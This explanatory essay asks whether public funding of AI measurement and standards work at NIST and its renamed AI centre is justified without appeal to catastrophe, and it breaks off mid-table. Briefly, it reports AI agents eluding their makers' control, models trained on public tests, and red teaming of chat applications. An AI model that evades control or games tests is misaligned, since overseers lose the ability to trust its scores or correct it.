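# Measurement science and AI standards as a public good, with catastrophic risk set aside

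## What shared measurement is and what the question assumes

Measurement science, or metrology, is the study of how to make measurements accurate and comparable, and how to state their uncertainty. Governments pay for it in fields such as electricity, chemistry and manufacturing, where everyone uses the results and few firms would fund the work alone. People tend to ask whether governments should do the same for AI when they are worried about an AI catastrophe, but the question can also come up when a hospital is deciding whether to buy an AI system.

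Suppose two companies offer a hospital programs that read chest X-rays for pneumonia. The first reports an accuracy of 91% and the second 94%, each from its own test. The first company used 1,000 scans, half of them from patients with pneumonia. The second used 5,000 scans from a screening clinic, where only 4% of patients had it. A program that answered "healthy" every time would score 96% on the clinic's scans, higher than the second company's product. A program that catches 80% of pneumonia cases and correctly clears 98% of healthy patients would score 89% on the first company's test (half of 80 plus half of 98) and 97% on the second's. That eight-point difference comes only from the mix of patients, and it is larger than the three-point difference between the companies' reported scores. These numbers are invented, but the problem is real. The hospital cannot tell from the two scores which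 product is better, even though neither company has lied.

The hospital lacks a common test. An evaluation is any structured test of what an AI system does, and a benchmark is an evaluation that uses a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule to compare systems. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) covers a recent example, DualChem, which Scale AI developed with the US government. It has 600 chemistry questions, curated by experts and reviewed by PhD-level evaluators. Scale tested roughly 30 leading AI models on it. They generally got about 50% right, and the best got about 67%. These scores are comparable because all the models were tested on the same questions, unlike the hospital's 91% and 94%. They may not predict how useful a model would be to a working chemist.

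A benchmark also leaves many questions open, such as whether a missed pneumonia counts the same as a false alarm, which patients belong in the sample, and how a company should report a result that changes from one run to the next. When an industry settles such questions, it records the answers in a documentary standard, an agreed written specification or practice. The word "documentary" distinguishes it from a physical reference, such as a fuel sample of known sulfur content, which laboratories use to calibrate instruments.

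Economists use the term infratechnology for the shared technical tools, such as test methods and reference data, that an industry needs in order to develop, make and sell products. *The Roles and Economic Impacts of Technology Infrastructure* (Tassey 2008) classes a semiconductor device as a private good and the method for measuring the thickness of the wafer beneath it as infrastructure. Another of Tassey's examples resembles the hospital's problem. A communications company that needs thousands of kilometres of optical fibre must find out whether the fibre meets its specifications for bandwidth, signal loss and the consistency of the core. Without agreed acceptance tests, buying becomes slow and expensive, and an innovative seller can lose its lead during the delay. In Tassey's account, the need for such tests grows as firms specialize, because a buyer has to check what the seller delivered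 each time a product passes from one company to the next. Tassey was NIST's senior economist and so had a stake in the conclusion. The fibre example is convincing about the need for agreed tests, but it doesn't show who should pay for them.

The usual argument for publicly funding measurement is that it is a public good, meaning that one person's use doesn't leave less for others and that people who don't pay are hard to exclude. A published method for testing X-ray software comes close. The thousandth hospital can follow it without making it less useful to the other 999, and nobody can easily stop a hospital that contributed nothing from using it, which is also why each firm is tempted to let another one pay. Test questions fit the definition less well than methods do. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that models learn widely distributed tests and "overfit" to them, which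 means they do well on those questions without becoming equally good at the task the questions are meant to measure. A developer that trains on a public test therefore makes it slightly worse for everyone else.

### NIST and its AI centre

In the United States much of this work falls to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a non-regulatory agency of the Commerce Department. NIST's research partner MITRE summarizes the agency's mission as promoting innovation and industrial competitiveness by advancing measurement science, standards and technology. Most of its work is unrelated to AI. NIST calibrates instruments, supplies reference materials, accredits laboratories, provides time services and runs an office of weights and measures.

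NIST's AI work predates the current alarm about AI. Anthropic's *An AI Policy Tool for Today* (2023), an AI developer's appeal for a larger NIST budget, cites MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that helped drive progress in computer vision in the 1990s. Researchers built it from NIST's handwriting databases. NIST's *Advancing Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) divides the agency's current AI work into fundamental research, applied research, measurement science for testing, and voluntary standards and guidelines, including the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), a voluntary guide to managing AI risks. NIST also coordinates the federal government's part in AI standards. In July 2026 it launched a testbed program whose first phase covers quantum science, genomics and public safety (Bennet, 2026, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*). Knowing which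 model reads a genome correctly is useful even to people who don't fear an AI takeover.

A small centre inside NIST tests the most advanced AI systems and has had three names. The Biden administration created it as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and NIST (2025) confirmed that it would stay within the agency. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. In autumn 2026 the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

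The latest name reflects Executive Order 14434, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. It directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where they used to write "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The law firm Wiley, in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), explains that the order changes the terminology but not the range of technologies that federal law covers. By the next day, NIST's general AI page, *Super intelligence* (2017), carried the new wording. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both terms side by side on several other departments' websites. In a NIST document, "SI system" now means what "AI system" meant before the order, so the term can apply to systems that aren't superhuman at anything.

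The centre's current mandate, which NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out, makes it industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and joint research on commercial systems. It has six tasks:

- develop guidelines and best practices for measuring and improving security, and help industry develop voluntary standards;
- reach voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons;
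- assess the capabilities of American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign ones, and the state of international competition;
- look for security vulnerabilities, backdoors and malign foreign influence in adversaries' systems;
- coordinate evaluation methods and assessments with other federal bodies, including the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies;
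- represent US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, and work for US dominance of international standards.

The second renaming changed the job little. The tasks in the June 2025 announcement, as reported by SSTI, which follows technology policy, begin with nearly the same words as before, with "AI" in place of "SI".

It is less clear what the centre manages to do. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, reported that the centre was allocated $10 million a year, had no permanent director and had halted publication of its research. Two former officials told the AP that the centre's leaders had also been asked to report informally to a White House office, which worried critics who want its findings free of politics. Others thought that closeness to the president might bring it prominence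 and money. Sixteen days later the centre did publish a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the help a model gives people beyond what they could already do. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comment on the draft until 22 February 2027. The guide deals with method, so it does not replace the reports on particular models whose disappearance Congress had begun asking about in August.

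Most of this mandate concerns national security and foreign competition, and very little of it concerns the hospital. The closest the centre has come to an ordinary buyer's problem is a memorandum with the General Services Administration, under which, according to NIST, the centre supports evaluation when the federal government procures AI. Anyone defending public spending on AI measurement without appealing to catastrophe will have to rely on NIST's wider work at least as much as on CAISI.

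### The easy-alignment assumption

Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to do what its developers intend. Easy alignment is the assumption that ordinary engineering is enough to solve it, even for advanced systems.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes three scenarios. Easy alignment is the optimistic one, in which there is very little chance that safety failures in advanced AI lead to catastrophe, because existing techniques are largely sufficient. Anthropic names two such techniques: reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, and Constitutional AI, which trains it on feedback that an AI system gives based on written principles. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is a possible or even plausible outcome, and avoiding it takes a substantial scientific effort that can succeed. In the pessimistic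 scenario, the problem is essentially unsolvable, and nobody should build very advanced systems.

Anthropic did not say which scenario holds, but it considered a wide range plausible. It added that the most pessimistic scenarios might look just like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. A long run of well-behaved products would therefore be weaker evidence that alignment is easy than it seems. AI products have not all behaved well in 2026 anyway. In the same story that ABC News carried, AP described mounting reports of out-of-control AI agents and alarm in September over systems that eluded their makers' control.

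Easy alignment is therefore an assumption made for the sake of argument, not a finding about current AI. We make it because catastrophe tends to outweigh every other consideration. If a program has even a small chance of saving the world, its effect on hospital purchasing is negligible by comparison, and nobody bothers to estimate it. With catastrophe set aside, the smaller benefits have to justify the cost by themselves. If they do, people who disagree bitterly about AI risk could still agree on the budget. Otherwise, supporters of the spending need the argument from catastrophe and ought to make it openly.

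Assuming that alignment is easy does not rule out a chemical attack planned with a chatbot's help, because an obedient system obeys bad people too. Anthropic lists intentional misuse among the main risks that remain in its optimistic scenario, along with toxic output, widespread automation and shifts in international power. Leaving out catastrophe altogether means also setting aside catastrophic misuse. That removes much of the value of a test like DualChem, which measures how far models assist with chemistry that could serve good or bad ends. Ordinary harms still count, so a test gets credit if it stops a hospital from buying software that leaks patient records.

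Even if alignment is easy, products can differ in quality. An obedient system does what its developer intended, which doesn't guarantee that it suits the hospital. It can still be less accurate than a rival, fail when the server is busy, or cost four times as much per scan. It may have learned from the X-rays of adults when the hospital treats children. Similarly, the models that get half of DualChem's questions wrong do so because they don't know enough chemistry, not because they are disobeying their developers.

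Shared tests would still be useful even if an obedient and highly capable AI system could run the comparison for the hospital. The system would certainly make the work cheaper, but it would still need the parts of a test that are worth sharing: scans with confirmed diagnoses, from patients like the hospital's own, and a scoring rule that both sellers accept.

### The test for public funding

A program can be useful without being worth public money. The test has three steps: count only the benefits that do not come from preventing catastrophe, subtract whatever other suppliers would have provided anyway, and compare the remainder with the cost. Write *B* for those benefits, *S* for the part of them that people would have enjoyed without the program, and *C* for the program's cost. Public funding passes if

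*B* − *S* > *C*.

Suppose a public test of X-ray software spares 400 hospitals from running their own trials, saving each $25,000 in staff time. Then *B* is $10 million. The test costs $3 million to build and maintain. If a hospital association would otherwise have organized a cruder test, worth $8 million to the same hospitals after its own costs, the public program adds only $2 million of benefit, which is less than it costs. If the association's test would have been worth only $4 million, the program adds $6 million, well above its cost. The hospitals would be equally grateful in both cases, so a user satisfaction survey can't show whether the program was worth funding. That depends on *S*, which depends on the counterfactual, what would have happened without the program, and nobody can observe that.

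Few existing arguments for public funding are in a form this test can use. In a 2023 post arguing for NIST funding, Anthropic expected better measurement to make AI systems safer, raise public trust through independent validation, give the government confidence in advanced systems, promote innovation, and create a market for certification. The benefits to trust, innovation and certification remain largely intact when catastrophic risk is set aside. The gains in safety and government confidence remain in part, since ordinary faults also hurt people. The post therefore offers several good reasons for funding even if alignment is easy, but it puts no dollar value on any of these benefits and does not estimate how much of each the industry would have supplied for itself.

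## How physical measurements are made comparable, and what AI tests lack

A household can't check its own electricity meter, yet it has little reason to fear that one company's kilowatt-hour is bigger than another's. The United States had more than 100 million of these meters in service in the mid-1990s, and Ramboz and Martzloff (1995), in *The Technical Impact of the NIST Calibration Service*, call the meter the "cash-register" of every utility. Buyers and sellers can trust the meter because a chain of comparisons connects it to a laboratory at NIST.

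### From the household meter to the national standard

A utility checks a household meter against a portable standard meter, a more accurate instrument that measures the same flow of electricity. It checks the portable standard against a reference meter in its laboratory, and a transportable standard links that reference meter to NIST. NIST derives the kilowatt-hour from other units instead of keeping a physical master copy. Nelson (1998), in *Power and Energy Measurements at NIST*, describes the Power Bridge, an apparatus that defines electric power in terms of voltage, resistance and capacitance. Adding up the power over a known time gives energy. A utility could derive the unit itself, and some used to, but Ramboz and Martzloff point out that repeating the work at many sites would cost much more overall.

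Measurements must be more accurate at each step from the meter in service to the manufacturer to the national laboratory. According to Link (1995), in *An Evaluation of the Economic Impacts*, the American metering code tolerated an average error of 2% for meters in service. Manufacturers adjusted new meters to within 0.1%, because a utility that tested only a sample might otherwise reject a good batch. To support that adjustment, NIST's measurements had to be accurate to better than 0.01%.

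Metrologists call a measurement result traceable when an unbroken chain of calibrations links it to a recognized reference, with the uncertainty stated at each step. A calibration establishes how an instrument's readings relate to known values. When NIST calibrates a standard meter, it records the meter's error but doesn't correct it because, as Link explains, an adjustment would make the meter's past record useless. Possolo, Bruce and Watters (2021) insist in *Metrological Traceability Frequently Asked Questions and NIST Policy* that only a measurement result can be traceable, never an instrument or a laboratory. A utility that uses a NIST-calibrated meter carelessly does not get traceable results. Even a traceable result may be too uncertain for its intended use.

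Laboratories keep track of the uncertainty in an uncertainty budget, a list of everything that could make the result wrong, with a size for each item. Suppose a meter shop has three items, each expressed as a standard deviation: 0.05% from the NIST calibration of its standard meter, 0.02% from drift since then, and 0.02% from scatter between repeated readings. If the three are independent, the shop takes the square root of the sum of their squares:

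√(0.05² + 0.02² + 0.02²) ≈ 0.057%.

Plain addition would give 0.09%, which is too pessimistic because independent errors partly cancel. Errors with a common cause don't cancel this way, so the formula understates their total. Squaring also makes the largest item dominate. The shop is invented, but its first figure is real. Link reports that in 1986 NIST's research reduced the uncertainty it could achieve for standard meters from 0.05% to 0.005%. With the new figure, the shop's total falls by about half, to 0.029%, although the shop has changed nothing. Further improvement at NIST would hardly help this shop, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty is the shop's own.

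NIST sells reference materials to laboratories that test materials. These are uniform and stable enough for a laboratory to check its own method on them. A certified reference material comes with a stated value, the uncertainty of that value and its traceability. Charpy specimens, which are notched metal bars that an impact-testing machine breaks to measure how much energy they absorb, are among the best sellers. If the reading is too far from the certified value, the machine needs attention. Beers and Kushmerick (2025), in *Measurement Services Update*, report that these bars help verify more than 1,400 machines in 60 countries, and that NIST sold 28,713 units of its roughly 1,100 reference materials in fiscal 2024.

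Laboratories also check one another through round-robin tests, in which the same object travels from one laboratory to the next and each measures it. *Transfer of the Kilowatthour*, a report on a joint project of the power industry and NIST's predecessor, describes a round robin with standard meters and tests of how shipping affected them. Uncertainty budgets make such comparisons informative. If two laboratories each state an uncertainty of 0.03%, their results should typically differ by about 0.04%, by the same square-root rule. If they differed by 0.2%, at least one laboratory would almost certainly have left something out of its budget. The metering code reproduced in TESCO's *Standards Accuracy Precision and Traceability* (2016) relies on this kind of check, since a utility that sends its standard directly to a national laboratory must choose a laboratory that appears in an international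 database of comparisons.

Accreditation adds an outside assessment of the laboratory itself. It is usually based on ISO/IEC 17025, an international documentary standard for testing and calibration laboratories. *Principals of NIST and Traceability* (Lawton, 2025) lists the standard's hallmarks as evaluating uncertainty, choosing and validating methods, reporting results, and establishing traceability. Accreditation means that a laboratory is competent to do specified tasks, not that the products it tests are approved.

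### The nearest AI equivalents

How well these methods carry over to AI depends on whether the AI system is the instrument or the thing being measured. The hospital's X-ray program is an instrument, since it takes in a scan and reports on the patient. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) treats clinical AI as an instrument and argues that hospitals should demand the same calibration from it as from any other device. For such a program, a set of scans with confirmed diagnoses serves the same purpose as a certified metal bar.

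A general-purpose chatbot fits the comparison less well. In a benchmark such as DualChem, the model takes the place of the electricity, and the questions, prompt and scoring software together are the instrument. The test set still resembles a reference material, because every laboratory can work from the same one. But its answer key contains only the right answers, not a known score for any model, so a laboratory can't use it to check whether its own set-up is working. A frozen model with an agreed score would be closer to the certified bar, because a laboratory could run it first and look for a fault if the score came out wrong.

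Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so their scores vary from run to run. *Toward Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes this variation from the uncertainty in estimating a score. Running the same questions a hundred times averages out the randomness but doesn't correct a wrong answer key, just as taking a hundred readings from a miscalibrated meter doesn't correct the meter's error.

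Measurements also need fixed conditions. Nelson's figure for the basic uncertainty of the Power Bridge, about 15 parts per million, applies at 120 volts, 5 amperes and 60 hertz. For a chatbot, the corresponding conditions are the exact prompt, the sampling settings that control randomness, any tools such as web search, the grader, and the model version. The scoring method matters too. An evaluator can look up the probability the model gives to each possible answer, or let the model write an answer and mark that. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) proposes recording which method was used and never pooling results from the two.

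The grader is often another language model with its own biases, and AI testing has something close to real calibration for correcting them. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents evalstats, a free software tool. People label a random sample of the graded answers, and the software uses their labels to correct the scores and the comparisons between models. This calibration goes back only one step, to the human labellers, and if they disagree about what a good answer is, there may be no higher reference to consult.

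Most AI testing is looser than this. The *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue et al., 2025), a research agenda that drew on a conference of more than 100 participants, concludes that current ways of measuring AI risk generally lack standardization, repeatability and precision. Laboratories can fix much of this without new science by writing down their prompts, running the same model and comparing results.

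### Measuring without a unit

Other gaps are harder to close. NIST can derive the watt-hour from more basic units, but reasoning has no unit, so nobody can derive a reasoning score that way. A model that gets 67% on DualChem does not know a third more chemistry than one that gets 50%. In *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, Perrier (2025) classes leaderboards as ordinal scales, which rank models without showing how far apart they are. Rankings from different subjects may not even combine into one overall order. Suppose three models rank A, B, C in chemistry, B, C, A in law, and C, A, B in programming. Then A beats B in two of the three subjects, B beats C in two, and C beats A in two, so "more capable" has no consistent meaning across the three. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Measurement and Evaluation* (2021), a draft plan, rules out a single meaningful metric for all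 of AI. NIST has evaluated AI systems since the late 1960s, starting with fingerprint identification, and has mostly done so one application at a time.

AI tests' lack of a unit matters less than it seems, because physical metrology often does without one too. *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* (Bilson, Cox and colleagues, 2025) cites the official vocabulary of metrology, in which the hardness of steel on the Rockwell C scale and the octane number of petrol are ordinal quantities, defined by agreed procedures and without units. Counting is an even closer parallel, since a benchmark score is a count of correct answers. When a technician finds 63 neutrophils among 100 white blood cells, Possolo and colleagues argue, the result can't be traceable to the international system of units, because nothing in that system defines a neutrophil.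 The technician needs a separate standard for what counts as one, such as a varied collection of reference images, and should report the result as 63 give or take 8. A benchmark needs an equally explicit standard for "correct". That would make scores comparable, but it wouldn't show that they measure reasoning, which is a question of construct validity.

The object being tested also changes. Possolo and colleagues stress that a NIST calibration applies to one particular device at the time of the test. Copies of one AI model version are more alike than meters from the same production line, so a single test can cover millions of users. A meter usually drifts slowly, so last year's calibration is still some guide to its present error, but last year's score for a chatbot may be for a model that its developer has since replaced under the same brand name.

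Bilson and colleagues, most of them at Britain's National Physical Laboratory, try to extend the existing measurement system to AI programs that sort things into classes. Classification does not count as measurement in the official vocabulary, and metrologists disagree about whether it should. Bilson and colleagues propose that the program give a probability for every possible class instead of a single answer. The proposal draws on existing frameworks in chemical analysis and clinical laboratory science, and ISO 33406:2024, the international standard for reference materials with qualitative properties, supports the same use of probabilities. The probabilities should reflect five sources of uncertainty: errors in the training data, inputs that fit more than one class, the choice of model, the estimates of its parameters, and errors in the new data. Later calculations can then use these probabilities.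 For example, if a patch of land is 70% likely to be forest holding 100 tonnes of carbon and 30% likely to be grassland holding 20, the expected amount is 76 tonnes.

Their own test on satellite images of Scotland shows how much can still go wrong. They trained a program on images from 2020 to recognize forest, cropland, grassland and settlements. Its error rate was 1.2% on other pixels from that year and 5.7% on images from 2021. On a scoring rule that penalizes confident mistakes, where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than guessing from how common each class is, the result worsened from 0.08 to 0.57. That suggests that many of the new errors had high stated confidence, so the probabilities did not adequately reflect the change of year. The reference labels were also weak, because they came from earlier maps and the team kept only pixels to which an earlier classifier had given a probability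 above 95%. The error rates therefore measure agreement with another program on the easier pixels.

Perrier's proposal is broader and much less developed. It would divide an AI system into layers and measure each with methods suited to it. Ordinary metrology would cover the hardware, where energy use has a unit and a true zero. Psychometrics, the field that infers traits such as intelligence from patterns of answers, would cover behaviour. A psychometric model could in principle turn raw scores into a scale on which equal differences mean equal amounts of ability. Perrier calls such a capability score hypothetical, and the paper outlines a research program without a worked measurement of an AI system.

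### Tests that a model can learn

Any competent laboratory can repeat a good physical test because the method leaves the tester few choices, and a meter can't be trained on the test. A developer can train an AI model on a test, however, and the more exactly an evaluator specifies the test, the easier that becomes. Making a chatbot test equally exact seems to require identical prompts, and a developer who has the prompts can train on them until the score is meaningless. The evaluator could instead ask experts to improvise questions that the developer can't foresee, but two groups of experts will improvise differently, so their results won't be comparable.

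This is a serious objection, though the problem isn't unique to AI. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected the official emissions test and reduced emissions only during it. The test was reproducible, but it didn't measure what those cars emitted on the road. European regulators kept a laboratory test and added one on the open road, where conditions vary.

A test can also be repeated without reusing its questions, which the objection overlooks. The technician who counts neutrophils doesn't get the same cells in every blood smear, and the "give or take 8" allows for that. An AI evaluator could likewise publish the rules for writing questions, keep the questions secret, draw a new set each time and include the extra scatter in the uncertainty budget. But it is hard to make every set equally difficult. When NIST makes a new lot of a reference material, it can measure the lot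 and certify a new value. A question's difficulty is harder to certify, because the evaluator has to try the question on people or models, and the result depends on which ones.

The comparison with physical metrology holds well for the X-ray program, which has confirmed diagnoses to serve as a reference. For a chatbot's general ability, the comparison is a good guide to laboratory practice but provides no fixed reference for the scores. It also makes references seem longer-lasting than AI tests are. Physical references need upkeep too. Beers and Kushmerick describe a NIST thermometry laboratory from the late 1980s that had to suspend most of its services because its equipment had worn out, and resumed most of them in 2024. That equipment lasted for decades, whereas a public AI test can lose much of its value once a new model is trained on it. A government that pays for shared AI tests should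 therefore expect to keep paying for new ones.

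## Deciding what an AI test measures

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers intend it to measure. If an AI test measures the wrong thing, writing fresh questions of the same kind doesn't help. Keller, Steed and Bergman give mathematical reasoning as an example in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post from NIST's AI centre. People often credit a model with this ability when they have only measured how accurately it answers a set of math problems.

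Most buyers care about a system's broader ability. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, observes that users don't really care how a system does on any particular benchmark. They want to know whether it can file their taxes, price their insurance or teach their children mathematics.

### From an ability to a score

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) divide a benchmark into the ability it is meant to measure, the tasks that stand in for that ability, and the rule for scoring them. They then examine what the benchmark's makers conclude from the scores. Their worked example is GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. GSM8K is far too easy to separate today's best models, but the same steps apply to harder tests.

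GSM8K is designed to probe informal reasoning through problems that need only basic arithmetic. The GSM8K paper attributes their difficulty to a mixture of reading comprehension and logical reasoning. This definition is clearer than most, but it still combines two skills. A model that misreads the problems can get the same score as one that reasons badly. Bean and colleagues suggest assessing how much each skill contributes.

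The next step is to choose the tasks. Suppose one problem asks how much a baker earns by selling 24 rolls at three for $2. Countless other problems also fit the definition, so the test is informative only if the chosen problems represent the rest. Bean and colleagues give AIME, a mathematics contest that bans calculators, as an example of an unrepresentative sample. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a good score doesn't predict how a model will do with larger ones. A model may also have seen the questions in training. Kearns cites studies in which changing only the names in arithmetic problems shifted scores drastically, which shouldn't happen if the scores reflect reasoning alone.

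The scoring rule can also fail. GSM8K uses exact matching, so the baker's answer has to be 16. A strict scorer might reject "sixteen dollars" from a model that reasoned correctly and accept 16 from a model whose two mistakes cancelled out. Arithmetic slips can also affect the score. GSM8K's creators gave their own model a calculator, and a laboratory that leaves it out may get a lower score for the same model. Bean and colleagues propose letting the model answer with an expression, such as 24 ÷ 3 × 2, which the scoring software then calculates.

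The last step is to make a claim based on the score, and broader claims need more evidence. "This model solved 95% of these problems" needs only an accurate count. "This model is good at grade-school math" also needs a representative sample and a fair scoring rule, and Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid for that purpose. "This model is good at mathematical reasoning" needs evidence that the result holds for new wording, larger numbers and other kinds of mathematics, which GSM8K can't supply.

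### How often benchmark makers check

To find out how common these weaknesses are, Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, most published between 2020 and 2024. A keyword search left 2,189 papers, and an AI model cut those to 522. Twenty-nine experts read these, kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models, and answered 21 questions about each.

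| What the benchmark's makers did | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| Defined what they were measuring | 78% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53% |
| Compared the benchmark with others of its kind | 35% |
| Compared models with people | 32% |
| Drew at least some tasks at random from a defined range | 17% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

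Although 78% of the benchmarks defined what they measured, reviewers classed nearly half of those definitions as contested. "Harmlessness", for example, has many possible meanings. About 43% of the benchmarks reused data from earlier ones, so a flaw in an old test can spread to new ones.

The review's eight recommendations are mostly ordinary good practice. Benchmark makers should define the ability they are testing, keep other skills from affecting the score, choose representative tasks, and admit the limits of reused data. They should also prepare for contamination, use statistics to compare models, study models' errors, and explain why the test is valid.

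The percentages are rough. One reviewer coded most of the papers, and where two reviewers coded the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, which matter a great deal to buyers. Its own validity is limited because it records what authors reported, and a test can be valid even if its makers never explained why. Still, only 16% of the papers reported any uncertainty or statistical test, and reviewer error could not plausibly turn that into a majority.

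### Comparing tests with one another

Psychologists can't observe intelligence or extraversion directly, so they compare the results of different tests. A test has convergent validity if its scores rise and fall with those of other tests of the same trait. It has discriminant validity if its scores don't closely follow those of tests of unrelated traits. By these standards, two mathematics benchmarks should rank models similarly, and neither ranking should closely match the one from a history quiz.

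This is harder to check for language models because bigger models tend to be better at everything. Suppose that, across many models, two mathematics benchmarks have a correlation of 0.90 with each other and 0.81 with a history quiz, and all three have a correlation of 0.90 with model size. The mathematics tests seem to measure almost the same thing as the quiz. But size alone would produce a correlation of 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81 between any two of the tests. The standard formula for removing the effect of size gives

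(0.90 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.90²) ≈ 0.47

for the two mathematics benchmarks and zero for mathematics and history. So the mathematics benchmarks do have something in common besides size, though much less than 0.90 suggests.

Kearns builds this idea into a fuller statistical model that combines two existing approaches. The first, a latent-factor model, treats each benchmark score as the result of a few hidden abilities plus measurement error, and estimates the abilities from the pattern of scores. When researchers apply one to language models, the main "ability" it finds is often little more than size. The second approach adapts scaling laws, which predict a language model's performance from its size. It replaces size with a few capability estimates condensed from the language model's benchmark scores, and uses them to predict performance on new tasks. It ignores measurement error, and its main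 estimate is also a proxy for size. In Kearns's model, size influences the abilities, and the abilities influence the scores, with some error. On results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public table of language model scores, it fitted better than ordinary latent-factor models on measures that penalize complexity. It also predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than the scaling-law approach.

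Kearns hopes that combining many imperfect benchmarks will average out their individual faults. This works only if the faults are independent, and benchmarks that reuse each other's questions share many faults. If every mathematics benchmark consists of tidy exam problems, their results may all agree and still be poor evidence of whether a model can do a company's accounts.

### NIST's draft guidance

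Keller and colleagues list open questions about whether measurements are valid, how to interpret results, and how to measure AI in real use. They ask, for instance, how well tests of general problem-solving predict performance on specific tasks and how to measure productivity in different fields, both of which a buyer would want to know.

So far NIST's answers are mostly about procedure. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft guide, AI 800-2, in January 2026. It covers benchmarks that software can run and grade, and has three stages:

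1. Define the objective of the evaluation and select benchmarks that meet it.
2. Design the test protocol, run it, track the results and look for bugs.
3. Analyze the results, including their uncertainty (for which NIST has a separate publication, AI 800-3), share the details and data, and qualify the claims.

Some of this advice involves trade-offs. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which builds on the NIST draft, explains one of them. The guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. Evaluators should grade every model's answers the same way, but they needn't always use the same prompts. Identical prompts show how models respond to the same request. If the aim is to measure each model's best performance, a prompt that suits only one model is unfair to the others.

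A more basic criticism is that accuracy leaves out reliability. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on a study of 14 leading models that used more than 500 benchmark runs and 12 measures of reliability. The measures cover whether an AI agent behaves consistently, copes with changed conditions, can predict when it is likely to fail, and avoids serious harm when it does fail. Suppose two agents each complete 70% of 100 tasks. The first always succeeds at the same 70 tasks. The second has a 70% chance on every task, so it completes any given task five times in a row only 17% of the time (0.7⁵). A business could give the first agent its 70 tasks and keep the other 30 for people, but it would have to check everything the second one did.

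The Princeton University researchers found that accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, while overall reliability improved only slightly. They call the findings preliminary, and newer models may do better. Their point about measurement would still hold, because an accuracy score can't distinguish the two agents. They asked NIST to make reliability a standard objective in the final guide.

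In August 2026 NIST published a broader draft, AI 200-2, which sets out a method for designing a test around an organization's own needs. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) takes its name from "test, evaluation, verification and validation", which the AI RMF also calls for. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, lists its four stages:

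1. *Articulate and organize*: decide what the organization wants to learn.
2. *Define and construct*: choose what to measure and build the assessment.
3. *Apply and measure*: run it.
4. *Synthesize and interrogate*: work out what the results mean for the decision.

The assessment consists of "Events" and "Tools" that produce data on "Blocks", NIST's units for the concepts of interest. For a hospital, an Event might be a trial on its own X-rays, a Tool might be a questionnaire for its radiologists, and a Block might cover missed cases.

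Marks, a risk consultant, values this flexibility and fears that organizations will turn the framework into another checklist. Tailoring tests is useful because an employer who is afraid of overlooking strong candidates needs a different scoring rule for hiring software than one who mainly wants to screen out weak ones. But if two hospitals design different tests, neither can save work by using the other's scores, a drawback Marks doesn't discuss. A shared method for designing tests is still a public good, but it saves each buyer less work than a shared result would.

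AI 800-2 and AI 200-2 both appear to still be drafts as of early December 2026. Public comment closed in March for AI 800-2 and in October for AI 200-2. The international guide from July still links to the draft of AI 800-2, so evaluators abroad are already using an unfinished document.

### What happens when people use the system

People using an AI system can rephrase a request, notice a mistake or believe a wrong answer, but a benchmark question stays the same whatever the system has just said. NIST's program for Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) tries to capture some of these reactions. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues describe its pilot, in which five organizations submitted seven applications for one or more of three scenarios: discussing a television series without spoilers, planning meals and planning travel. NIST tested the applications with fixed prompts, with "red teamers"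 who tried to make them break their rules, and with ordinary users. Annotators assessed the conversations, and human testers filled in questionnaires.

NIST (2025) gives example scores for three of the applications, on a scale from 0 to 10 where higher means riskier:

| Application | Fixed prompts | Red teaming | Ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
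| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

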